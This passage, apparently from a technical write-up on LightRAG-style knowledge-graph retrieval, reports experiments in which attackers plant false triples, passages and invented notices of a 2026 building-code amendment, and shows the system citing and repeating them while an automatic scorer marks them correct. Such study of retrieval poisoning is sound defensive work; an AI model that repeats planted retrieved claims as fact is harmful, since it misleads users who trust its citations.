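| Public facts, triple planted by an attacker | 30% | 6% |
| Private facts, 95% of triples true | 50% | 86% |
| Private facts, triple planted by an attacker | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best argument against teaching models to distrust their context. On private facts, distrust lowers the score by 36 points when the graph is mostly right and barely helps when somebody has attacked the graph, because the model has no better answer of its own. The same is true of new facts. People add retrieval for exactly these cases, so a model that rejects what it can't confirm from memory loses most of the benefit of retrieval.

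For well-known facts, some distrust of retrieved triples is worthwhile, because a single level of trust that does well on average leaves a targeted question vulnerable to false triples. It would be better to vary the level of trust by source, so that the model follows a signed company record closely and a recent anonymous edit much less. The system would then need to keep each triple's source, which LightRAG's descriptions don't include.

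### What a citation can establish

Many systems list the triples or documents behind an answer, and some check these citations automatically. These checks can confirm that the cited triple was in the prompt and supports the answer, but not that the triple is true. If the graph contains (Wales, contained in, France) and the system answers that Cardiff is in France, the answer is wrong even though the citation is accurate.

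In the LightRAG thesis, when one passage was planted per question, the system cited it in all 450 answers. With five planted passages per question, they made up about 42% of all references. Without the source filter, the model that checked answers against their evidence tended to be more confident about wrong answers than right ones, because the planted text supported the wrong answers so well.

The researcher also planted three invented notices of a 2026 amendment. All 18 answers cited them and repeated their false values. One gave the correct stair width, 800 mm, as the 2019 rule and 900 mm as the amendment's replacement for it. The scoring program marked many of these answers correct because they contained the right number. A reader who checked the citation would have found a document that matched the answer, and would have needed the government's own publications to learn that no such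 amendment existed.
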